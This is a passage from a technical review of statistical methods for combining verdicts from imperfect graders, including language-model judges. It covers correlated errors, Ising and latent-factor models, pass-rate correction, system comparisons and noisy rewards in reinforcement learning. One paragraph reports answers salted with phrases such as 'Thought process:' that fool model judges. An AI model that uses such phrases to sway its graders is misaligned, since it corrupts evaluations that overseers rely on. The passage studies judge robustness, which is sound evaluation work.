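With the stricter threshold, the median share of false claims among those that a pair of models jointly accepted ranged from 8% to 37% across BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. The floor on this share, computed without labels, was 2% to 11%. Even these lower figures may be a reason for users to stop treating agreement between two models as confirmation.

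The paper also compares these results with Dawid–Skene estimates of the graders' error rates. Two graders can't both accept more false claims than the better of them accepts, so the better grader's estimated error rate should be an upper limit on their rate of false agreement. On IMDB, the measured rate exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. The estimates were too low for these pairs because the method counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

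Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. If two graders accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families. About half of false agreement comes from the first term, which depends only on the error rates. This is also why the probes, which were more accurate than the models' own answers, had less false agreement (9.1% against 13.3%) even though their errors were at least as correlated.

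The floor measures how common shared errors are but doesn't locate the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore ranked the jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the least confident 10%, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. This ranking needs no labels for the claims, although training the probes required labels. A classifier trained to recognize false agreements with labels from the same data set did better than the ranking for one type of probe and worse for the other. When it was trained only with labels from other data sets, it did worse for both types.

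The guarantee holds only if the two claims in a pair cannot both be true. If both are true, two graders who accept both are right, but the floor includes a shared error for them. Complements are easy to write for numerical answers and much harder for essays, where "well argued" and "badly argued" may both be partly true. A user who generates complements with a language model should check a sample by hand before relying on the floor.

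## Models that allow for shared errors

A user who finds signs of shared errors can drop some graders or replace conditional independence with a weaker assumption. Three main families of models allow graders to err together. The first sorts graders into groups that share a source of error, the second gives every pair of graders its own interaction, and the third adds hidden factors, such as a preference for long answers, that affect many graders at once. All three have more unknowns than the independence model and still rely on assumptions that can't be checked from the votes.

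### Groups with a common source

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, add a hidden layer between the truth and the votes. Each group of graders has a hidden source, which has its own verdict on every answer and is sometimes wrong. Each grader copies the verdicts of its group's source imperfectly. The sources err independently, and the graders make independent mistakes in copying them.

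A grader's Youden index is then the source's index multiplied by the index for how well the grader copies the source. Suppose that errors are symmetric, classes are balanced, and a source is 80% accurate (an index of 0.6). If graders 1 and 2 each repeat the source's verdict 90% of the time (an index of 0.8), each has an overall index of 0.48 and is 74% accurate. The covariance of their votes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while two independent graders of the same accuracy would have a covariance of 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23. The covariance of two graders' votes depends on how well they copy their source if they are in the same group, and on how accurate they are if they are in different groups.

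To find the groups without labels, Jaffe and colleagues give each pair of graders i and j a score. If r is the covariance of two graders' votes, the score is

sum over other graders k and l of |r_ij × r_kl − r_il × r_kj|.

If the graders are independent, both products equal v_i × v_j × v_k × v_l, so every term is zero. Adding three independent graders to the example, each 75% accurate, gives a covariance of 0.24 between a new grader and grader 1 or 2, and 0.25 between any two of the new graders. With exact covariances, the pair of graders 1 and 2 has a score of 0.61, and every other pair has 0.20. A clustering algorithm then groups the graders by these scores, and the program keeps the number of groups that best reproduces the covariances.

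The rest of the fit reuses the estimators for independent graders. Within each group, the program treats the source's verdict as the truth, estimates how well each member copies it, and infers what the source's verdicts were. It then treats the sources as the graders. This second step needs at least three groups, for the same reason that the independence model needs three graders.

Agreement within a group now has a limited effect on the final verdict. If ten copies of the 80% source all accept an answer, the odds that it is correct are about 4 to 1, because the source is wrong a fifth of the time. Ten independent graders, each 74% accurate, would give odds of about 35,000 to 1.

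Jaffe and colleagues tested the model on programs that laboratories around the world had built to detect cancer mutations in DNA. Each data set had about a hundred programs and more than 100,000 items. The table shows the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy), in percent.

| Data set | Best program | Majority | Independence, estimated accuracies | Independence, true accuracies | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
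| S1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| S2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Giving the independence rule the true accuracies did not improve it, so the grouped model's gain must come from combining the votes differently. The groups also helped in choosing a panel of five programs. Taking the best program from each group, and then the five best of those, gave errors of 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.5%, compared with 2.3%, 4.1% and 2.9% for the five programs with the highest estimated accuracies.

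The method has trouble with large groups of correlated graders. In a simulation with 20 graders, 10,000 items and one correlated group, it did about as well as a rule that knew the true model when the group had up to six members. With larger groups, it increasingly failed to identify the group.

### One vote per group

A simpler option is to give each group about one vote in total. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tests this on 13 language-model agents answering multiple-choice questions. The method groups agents either by base model or by how often they agree, and gives each agent in a group of k a weight of 1/k. It then re-estimates the agents' accuracies much as Dawid–Skene does.

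Grouping agents by their shared mistakes is circular without labels, because the program has to identify mistakes using its own estimate of the truth. If a large group determines that estimate, the program counts the group's shared mistakes as correct answers and does not reduce its weight.

On 10,000 questions from the MMLU exam, the method raised accuracy from 67.4% with majority voting to 70.7%. But the pool of agents favored the method, because its largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was also its weakest. Those six scored 43% to 49% on a smaller sample, while four agents built on Qwen2.5 scored 76% to 83%. Berti-Equille then tried 2,852 smaller pools from four benchmarks. Reducing the largest group's weight helped when that group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. No statistic computed without labels could distinguish the two cases.

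### Interactions between pairs

Balasubramanian and colleagues object that language-model judges rarely fall into separate groups. One judge may share training data with a second and a prompt with a third, and errors are correlated even across companies. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbors. With votes v coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and y as the true verdict,

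P(votes | y) ∝ exp( sum over j of h_j(y) × v_j + sum over pairs j, k of W_jk(y) × v_j × v_k ).

The number h_j sets how readily judge j accepts an answer. A positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to accept the same answer, and a negative W_jk makes them less likely to. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

Bayes' rule compares this expression for correct and incorrect answers, which gives

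log-odds = constant + sum of [h_j(correct) − h_j(incorrect)] × v_j + sum of [W_jk(correct) − W_jk(incorrect)] × v_j × v_k.

If the interactions are the same for correct and incorrect answers, the last sum is zero and the best rule is still a linear weighted vote, but its weights can be very different from the usual ones. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, one of three judges accepts 38% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones. The independence rule gives this judge's yes a weight of +3.08, but the right weight is −2.13, because the other two judges' votes already account for its higher acceptance rate on correct answers. For one pattern of votes, the independence rule gives a 97% probability that the answer is correct, when the true probability is 4%. That pattern occurs on only 0.25% of answers. Over all patterns, the independence rule is right 83.8% of the time and the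 best rule 86.2%.

If the interactions between judges differ for correct and incorrect answers, the best rule is quadratic in the votes, so a pair of votes can count for more or less than the sum of the two votes' separate weights. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and only a fifth of all answers are correct. The judges err independently on correct answers but tend to accept the same incorrect ones.

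| Votes | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers | Odds that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 64% | 19% | 0.84 |
| One yes, one no | 32% | 2% | 4.00 |
| Both no | 4% | 79% | 0.01 |

The best rule accepts an answer only when the judges disagree, and it is right 84.8% of the time. No weighted vote can implement this rule. The independence rule accepts an answer only when both judges accept it, and it is right 77.6% of the time. Rejecting every answer would be right 80% of the time.

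### Errors that more judges don't remove

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when judges share errors, the independence rule's error rate can stay above a fixed level no matter how many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance and the rule uses their true error rates. In the same case, the best rule's error rate falls to zero.

Applying the parameters from one of their simulations to a very large panel shows how this happens. In this example, 70% of answers are correct, and about 84% of judges vote no on each incorrect answer. On most correct answers about 98% of judges vote yes, but on the other 5.3% about 98% vote no. The independence rule rejects those answers because a large majority votes no, so it is wrong on 0.7 × 5.3% = 3.7% of all answers. The best rule treats an 84% majority for no as a sign of an incorrect answer and a 98% majority for no as a sign of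 a correct one.

That rule is optimal only if the user knows that the 98% majorities belong to correct answers. Someone who sees only the votes could just as well conclude that the panel finds some incorrect answers especially easy to reject. The theorem compares rules on the assumption that the user knows the relevant probabilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether their fitting algorithm learns the right ones.

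A second theorem covers a hidden factor, such as difficulty, that shifts all the judges' votes on an answer. Here too, the rule that assumes independence can remain worse than the best rule even with unlimited judges, although the best rule may still make errors.

### Six judges on three tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues fit the model with a version of EM. In each round, they use logistic regression to predict each judge's vote from the other judges' votes. They do this twice, once weighting answers by their current probability of being correct and once by their probability of being incorrect. This avoids summing the probabilities of all possible vote patterns, which number 64 for six judges and 8.6 billion for 33.

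The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. They decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was good. The statistical models were fitted to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The table shows accuracy on test items, averaged over 20 trials.

| Task | Equal weights | Independent weighted vote | Ising, same interactions | Ising, different interactions |
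|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The full model beats the independent weighted vote by 7 or 8 points. On the first two tasks, the simpler Ising model, whose final rule is still a weighted vote, achieves most of this gain. The comparison does not include the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether using a panel was worthwhile. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they tuned settings by hand "for best performance". If they judged performance by accuracy on labelled items, a user without labels should expect a smaller gain.

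### Separating quality from other factors

A separate interaction for every pair of judges is unnecessary if one cause, such as a preference for long answers, links them all. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a model with a weak hidden factor is approximately an Ising model in which the interaction W_jk is the product of two numbers, one for each judge. With 33 judges, the model then needs 33 numbers to describe the interactions instead of 528.

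Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, build on such factors. They assume that quality and a few confounders influence many judges, and that only some pairs of judges have direct links besides. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Without hidden factors, this matrix would have a zero for every pair with no direct link. Hidden factors fill in the zeros, but in a regular pattern, so that

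inverse covariance matrix = S − L.

S contains the direct links and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. L is the sum of a few rank-one matrices, one per hidden factor, so it has low rank. A program fits S and L to the measured matrix, with one penalty on the size of the entries in S and another that favors few factors in L.

**CARE-SVD** is for continuous scores and assumes that scores and factors follow a joint normal distribution. Each eigenvector of L gives one factor's loadings, which are how strongly each judge responds to that factor. The method assumes that the factor with the largest eigenvalue is quality and uses its loadings as the judges' weights.

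The eigenvectors match the real factors only if the factors are independent, differ in strength, and have orthogonal loadings. Orthogonal means that if we multiply each judge's loading on quality by its loading on length, the products add up to zero. If every judge responds positively to quality, length must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A preference for long answers that all the judges share therefore breaks the condition. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors, but the errors grow as the factors become closer in strength.

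**CARE-Tensor** is for cases where quality and the confounder are both yes-or-no, so there are four kinds of answer, such as good and long or bad and short. It uses S to split the judges into three sets with no direct links between them, then averages the products of three scores, one from each set. As with three independent graders, these averages are enough to recover the hidden classes, but there are now four instead of two. The calculation gives the frequency of each kind of answer and every judge's average score on it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer is good.

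This method requires the three sets to be independent once quality and the confounder are known, and the four kinds of answer to produce sufficiently different scores. It does not require orthogonal loadings. According to the theorem, the required number of answers grows slightly faster than the number of judges, and with the inverse square of the rarest kind's frequency. In a simulation with 12 judges and 10,000 items, using S to choose the sets reduced the error by more than a factor of ten compared with a random split.

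### Results on twelve benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. On each of six data sets with numerical ratings, such as simplified sentences, peer reviews and restaurant reviews, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error. The headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. But a majority vote combines numerical ratings poorly, and the reduction compared with a plain average was 9.2%. Compared with the best of the four baselines on each data set, CARE-SVD reduced the error by 3% to 25%, or about 10% on average.

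The other six data sets involve toxic comments or a choice between two texts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | Best of seven baselines | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 72.6 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
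| SHP | 63.4 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beats the plain average on all six data sets and the best baseline on five. CARE-SVD is worse than the plain average on three, by up to nine points. These results also required labels, because Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each data set to choose the penalties. That is 750 labelled items for a set of 5,000.

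Another test of CARE-Tensor used wrong answers containing phrases known to fool judges, such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the phrase, and CARE-Tensor accepted 0% to 50%. But the test included no correct answers, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

### Which factor is quality?

Separating the factors does not show which one is quality. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor as quality because Zhao and colleagues expect quality to influence more judges, and more strongly, than any confounder does.

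This can fail even when the separation is perfect. Suppose four judges respond only to quality and six respond only to length, all with the same strength and the same amount of independent noise. The loadings are orthogonal, so CARE-SVD can recover both factors. If each factor and each judge's noise has variance 1, the eigenvalues of L are 4/5 = 0.80 for quality and 6/7 = 0.86 for length. CARE-SVD therefore ranks the answers by length.

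Zhao and colleagues produced the same failure in a simulation where most scores depended only on a confounder. As the confounder became stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but in this test it received the correct split of the judges and used a small labelled sample to decide which recovered classes were good. Without labels, it sorts the classes by the strongest factor in L, so it depends on the same guess.

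The guess has worked so far on real data. Zhao and colleagues tried each recovered factor as the quality factor on the six sets of ratings, and the strongest factor gave the smallest error every time. Two of the sets had only one recovered factor, so only the other four test the guess.

The panel in another test had ten language models, two people, and two simple programs that responded to length or certain words. Loadings on the strongest factor were 0.10 and 0.04 for the programs, 0.34 for each person, and 0.66 to 0.80 for four of the language models. The factor may therefore reflect what the models have in common more than what people value.

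Zhao and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, preferring a factor with similar loadings across many competent judges over one that only a few judges respond to. This rules out a quirk of one or two judges but not a widespread preference for length, and it would pick length again in the ten-judge example. The safer alternative is to compare each factor with a small set of human-rated answers, called anchors. Choosing among a few factors should take far fewer labels than measuring every judge's accuracy. But anchors can't help if every judge responds to quality and length in the same proportion, because the scores then contain only one factor, a mixture of the two.

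Users can also compare the factors with features they can measure. On peer reviews, one factor that CARE-SVD classed as a confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. A similar correlation for the supposed quality factor would be a reason to check that factor against labels.

### When a simpler model is better

More flexible models need more data. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the table of votes.

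| Model | 3 graders | 4 graders | 6 graders | 33 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 7 | 9 | 13 | 67 |
| Ising, same interactions | 10 | 15 | 28 | 595 |
| Ising, different interactions | 13 | 21 | 43 | 1,123 |
| Observable frequencies | 7 | 15 | 63 | 8.6 billion |

Neither Ising model has enough equations with three graders, and the full model still has too few with four. Larger panels have plenty of equations, but most possible vote patterns never occur in a real sample. The grouped model is much smaller, with 89 unknowns for 33 graders in eleven groups of three, not counting the choice of groups.

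The problem is also harder than the number of unknowns suggests. An Ising model with no hidden verdict can exactly match every grader's acceptance rate and every pair's agreement rate. So once a model allows any interaction between any two graders, these rates alone provide no evidence about accuracy. Evidence about accuracy has to come from patterns among three or more graders, which take more answers to measure.

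A hundred answers to one question are too few to fit hundreds of interactions among 33 graders. FUSE chooses its thresholds to reduce dependence between graders instead of modelling it. Even with more data, a more flexible model doesn't always help. Jaffe and colleagues mention an earlier model with interactions between all pairs of classifiers, whose creators found that it did not improve accuracy.

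The simple model can be useful with little data if errors are close to independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated six independent judges on 200 answers. When some of the judges were worse than chance, weights learned without labels raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% in one setting and from 52.0% to 61.1% in another. When all six were good, the gain was 0.2 points.

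## How errors in the estimates reach the verdicts

People use estimated error rates to weight votes, to correct a reported pass rate, to choose among sampled answers, and to reward a model during training. An error in these estimates that barely affects a weighted vote can reverse a comparison between two systems or make training harmful.

### From accuracy to weight

A log-odds weight depends on the ratio of a grader's right verdicts to its wrong ones. If a user overstates an accuracy of 0.90 as 0.95, the ratio rises from 9 to 19 and the weight rises by 0.75. Overstating 0.60 as 0.65 raises the ratio only from 1.50 to 1.86, which adds 0.21 to the weight. The slope of the weight is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4.2 at an accuracy of 0.60, 11.1 at 0.90 and 101 at 0.99. Because the slope increases with accuracy, overstating a good grader's accuracy distorts its weight more than understating it by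 the same amount. Understating 0.90 as 0.85 lowers the weight by only 0.46.

Estimates made without labels are also least precise for the best grader. In the panel with accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, multiplying the standard errors for 1,000 unlabelled answers by the slopes gives standard errors of 0.28, 0.13 and 0.09 for the weights. The best grader's weight is therefore about three times as uncertain as the worst grader's.

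### From weight to verdict

The margin of a weighted vote is the difference between the total weights of the two sides. Errors in the weights can change the verdict only if together they exceed this margin. The table shows what happens in the same panel, with balanced classes, when a user overstates the strongest grader's accuracy as 0.95. The confidence is the winning side's probability, calculated from the weights.

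| Votes | Share of answers | Margin with true weights | Confidence with true weights | Confidence with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 4.43 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Third grader dissents | 23% | 2.74 | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Second grader dissents | 15% | 1.66 | 84.0% | 91.7% |
| Strongest grader dissents | 11% | 0.04 | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The error of 0.75 changes the verdict only in the last row, where the vote now follows the strongest grader instead of the other two. Accuracy falls by 0.2 points to 90.0%, the same loss as when a user overrated this grader at 0.92. The error has a larger effect on the stated confidence, which averages 94.2%, about four points above the actual accuracy. In the last row, the stated confidence is 67.1% for a side that is right 49.1% of the time.

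If the graders are conditionally independent, the odds that the winning side is right are e^m, where m is the vote's true margin. A margin of 0.2 means a probability of 55%, so reversing the verdict lowers accuracy on those answers by ten points. Small errors in the weights can reverse only votes with small margins, where reversals lose the least accuracy. This limit on the loss no longer holds when graders share errors, because the margin then doesn't reliably indicate the odds. The correlated pair, for example, was 97% confident but only 57% accurate.

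Berend and Kontorovich turn the argument about margins into a bound on the error rate. For n independent graders and balanced classes, they define

Φ = sum of (p_i − ½) × w_i.

The average margin in favor of the truth is 2Φ. With exact weights, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−Φ/2). Suppose instead that each weight comes from a sample of labelled answers large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated weight is within ε of the true one. The errors can then shift the total by at most εn, and the bound becomes

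δ + e^(−(2Φ − εn)² / (8Φ)),

provided that εn is less than 2Φ. As ε and δ shrink, this approaches the bound for exact weights.

The bound is loose. For 15 graders who are each 80% accurate, the bound with exact weights is 4.4%, while the true error rate is 0.4%. If every weight may be off by 0.2, the bound rises to 16.5% plus δ. Counting the possible vote splits gives a much tighter bound. The weight errors can total at most 3.0, and a nine-to-six vote has a margin of 4.2, so only eight-to-seven votes can change. These occur on 1.7% of answers, and reversing all of them would raise the error rate to 1.5%.

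The theorem assumes labelled samples, but the argument about margins holds however the weights are estimated. Without labels, the main difficulty is finding a reliable value of ε, because a shared error can push several weights in the same direction.

With very small samples, log-odds weights can go badly wrong. A grader with 80% accuracy has an 11% chance of getting all of ten labelled answers right, and it would then get an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich consider two safer weights. One is the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is always finite. The other adds imaginary observations, as the priors used with EM do. With one success and one failure added, a grader that gets ten out of ten right has a weight of log 11 = 2.40.

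Berend and Kontorovich compared these weights in simulations with five experts. When they drew the experts' accuracies at random between 0 and 1, the plain log-odds weights outperformed accuracy minus one half only with about 60 or more labelled answers per expert. The weights with imaginary observations were best throughout, as expected, since they were based on the same distribution of accuracies as the simulation. Berend and Kontorovich also conjecture that, when the accuracies are known exactly, using accuracy minus one half is at most 6.25 points worse than using the optimal weights. A user with few labels therefore loses little by choosing cautious weights.

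### Correcting a pass rate

Many users want to know how often a model is right overall and don't need a verdict on each answer. They often report the share of answers that a judge accepts, which generally differs from the share that are correct. If the true rate is θ, the equation that Weaver uses for a grader's acceptance rate becomes

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

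Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is the Youden index (J). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 accepts 70% of answers. The corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.60 = 66.7%. If the user believes the specificity is 0.80, the formula gives 0.50 / 0.70 = 71.4%, so the correction raises the estimate when it should lower it. This judge's raw rate is right only when the true rate is 75%. Below that, the raw rate is too high, so a model that is right 30% of the time would appear to score 48%. Above 75% it is too low, and a model that is right 95% of the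 time would appear to score 87%.

Differentiating the formula shows that a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about (1 − θ) / J points, and a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by about θ / J points in the opposite direction. In the example, these changes are 0.56 and 1.11 points. Errors in specificity matter more for weak models, which get most answers wrong, and errors in sensitivity matter more for strong ones. Both kinds of error have a larger effect when J is smaller.

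Shared errors usually make users overestimate J, so the correction is too small. Suppose a judge had the measured sensitivity and specificity of the first hearing test that Spencer discusses, and 20% of answers were correct. The judge would accept 45.4% of answers. Correcting that figure with the test's estimated sensitivity and specificity would give 45.6%, more than twice the true 20%.

The formula sometimes produces an impossible rate. If the judge with specificity 0.70 accepted only 25% of answers, the corrected rate would be −8%. When sampling error is too small to explain such a value, the assumed error rates must be wrong for these answers.

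### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate the error rates from answers with human labels, of which m₁ are correct and m₀ incorrect. If the judge grades n further answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[P(1 − P) / n + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t) / m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s) / m₁] / J²,

where P is the observed rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity.

In the example with a corrected rate of 66.7%, the 95% interval is about ±9.5 points when the judge grades 1,000 answers and its error rates are estimated from 200 labeled answers, half correct and half incorrect. Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report the raw rate with an interval of ±2.8 points. Grading unlimited answers would narrow the corrected interval only to ±8.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimated error rates.

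Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw intervals almost never did, except at a few rates where the bias was small. They also tested six models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

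A user with 200 labels could instead skip the judge and estimate the rate directly from the labels. In the example, this gives an interval of ±6.5 points, which is narrower than the judge can provide even with unlimited answers. A theorem by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that, for a judge with symmetric errors, correction can beat direct estimation only if the judge is at least 85.4% accurate. At 90% accuracy, correction is better when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

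The correction still works if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, because sensitivity and specificity describe each class separately. It fails if either rate differs between the two sets. When that difference has a measurable cause, such as answer length, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest grouping the answers by that property, correcting each group with its own error rates and averaging the results.

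### Comparing two systems

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems' answers, the observed difference between their pass rates is J times the true difference. The gap shrinks, but the better system still comes out ahead as long as J is positive. Different error rates can reverse the order. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies this problem for teams that decide whether to release a new version of an AI product. With J measured on the old version,

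observed difference = J × true difference + (change in sensitivity) × (new pass rate) − (change in specificity) × (1 − new pass rate).

In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, so J is 0.85. The new version is right 65% of the time, an improvement of 2.0 points, but the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's answers. The observed difference is 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25 points, so the improvement looks like a decline. Testing more answers reduces the random error in this result but does not remove the bias.

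Applying one shared correction to both systems divides this bias by J, which makes it larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.53 and 0.18. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

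| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw difference and the shared correction both favor the wrong model, with intervals that exclude zero. Separate corrections avoid that false certainty, but their intervals are too wide to be useful.

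PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers among those with human labels, then adds λ times the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. It chooses λ to reduce the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. Its estimates ranked the better model first here but overstated the difference between the models about threefold. The method requires the labelled answers to resemble the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that an estimator of this kind is biased when the two sets have different shares of correct answers.

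Fiedler treats a small difference in J between models as necessary for a shared correction, but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between their values of J was within sampling error for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero.

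A user who estimates error rates from agreement alone faces the same danger, because judges tend to favor models similar to themselves.

### Choosing among sampled answers

In best-of-N selection, most candidate answers to a hard question are wrong, so even a small false positive rate matters. Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are correct and a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. On average, it accepts 4.5 correct answers and 9.5 incorrect ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct. A user who believes that the specificity is 0.99 would expect the grader to accept only 0.95 incorrect answers, and would conclude that 83% of the accepted answers are correct.

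| Share of answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct | With specificity misjudged as 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The user could notice the mistake from the number of accepted answers, which is 14 instead of the expected five or six or so. But a user who doesn't know the class balance may instead conclude that the question is easier than it is. If they correct the 14% acceptance rate using the wrong specificity, they will estimate that 14.6% of all the answers are correct and that 94% of the accepted ones are.

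With a single yes-or-no grader, any accepted answer ranks above any rejected one, so a wrong specificity estimate doesn't change which answer wins. The error still affects what the user does next, such as whether they return the answer without asking a person to check it.

The effect on the ranking is also small in a panel. The gap between this grader's yes and no should be 4.4 in log-odds, but the user would set it at 6.8. The grader's vote would then count about 1.5 times as much as an equally good grader's, which is enough to break a tie but not to outweigh two such graders.

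Sampling more answers doesn't make up for the grader's errors. If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, it is right 32% of the time whether there are 100 candidates or 10,000. To do better, it needs a grader with finer scores and a stricter threshold. If a threshold admits 20% of correct answers and 0.1% of incorrect ones, 91% of the answers it admits are correct. If it admits 0.5% of incorrect answers instead, only 68% are correct.

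Large-scale selection therefore depends on false positive rates too small to estimate from a modest sample. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand labelled incorrect answers would contain only about one false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, reports a theoretical result that the accuracy selection can reach depends on how a grader behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers, and that tests with few samples can't predict this.

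### Rewards in training

Graders also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers with above-average rewards.

If the grader's errors are random, a correct answer receives an average reward equal to the grader's sensitivity, and an incorrect answer receives one minus its specificity. The difference between these averages, J, would be 1 with a perfect grader, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. When J is 0, correct and incorrect answers receive the same average reward. When J is negative, incorrect answers receive more, so training makes the model worse.

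Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that also divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, within each group of answers. If x is the chance that the model answers a question incorrectly, their simplest model is

rate of change of x = −η × (J / σ) × x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether errors become rarer or more common. For a question that the model gets right half the time, a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 gives 61% of the speed of a perfect one, close to its J of 0.60.

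Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against a set of tests and randomly reversed some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems. The table shows the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
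|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. A grader that rejects 70% of correct programs still helps if it never accepts an incorrect one. But the total collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than expected from a signal a tenth as strong as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because programs that exceeded the length limit received no reward, which may have lowered the real J further.

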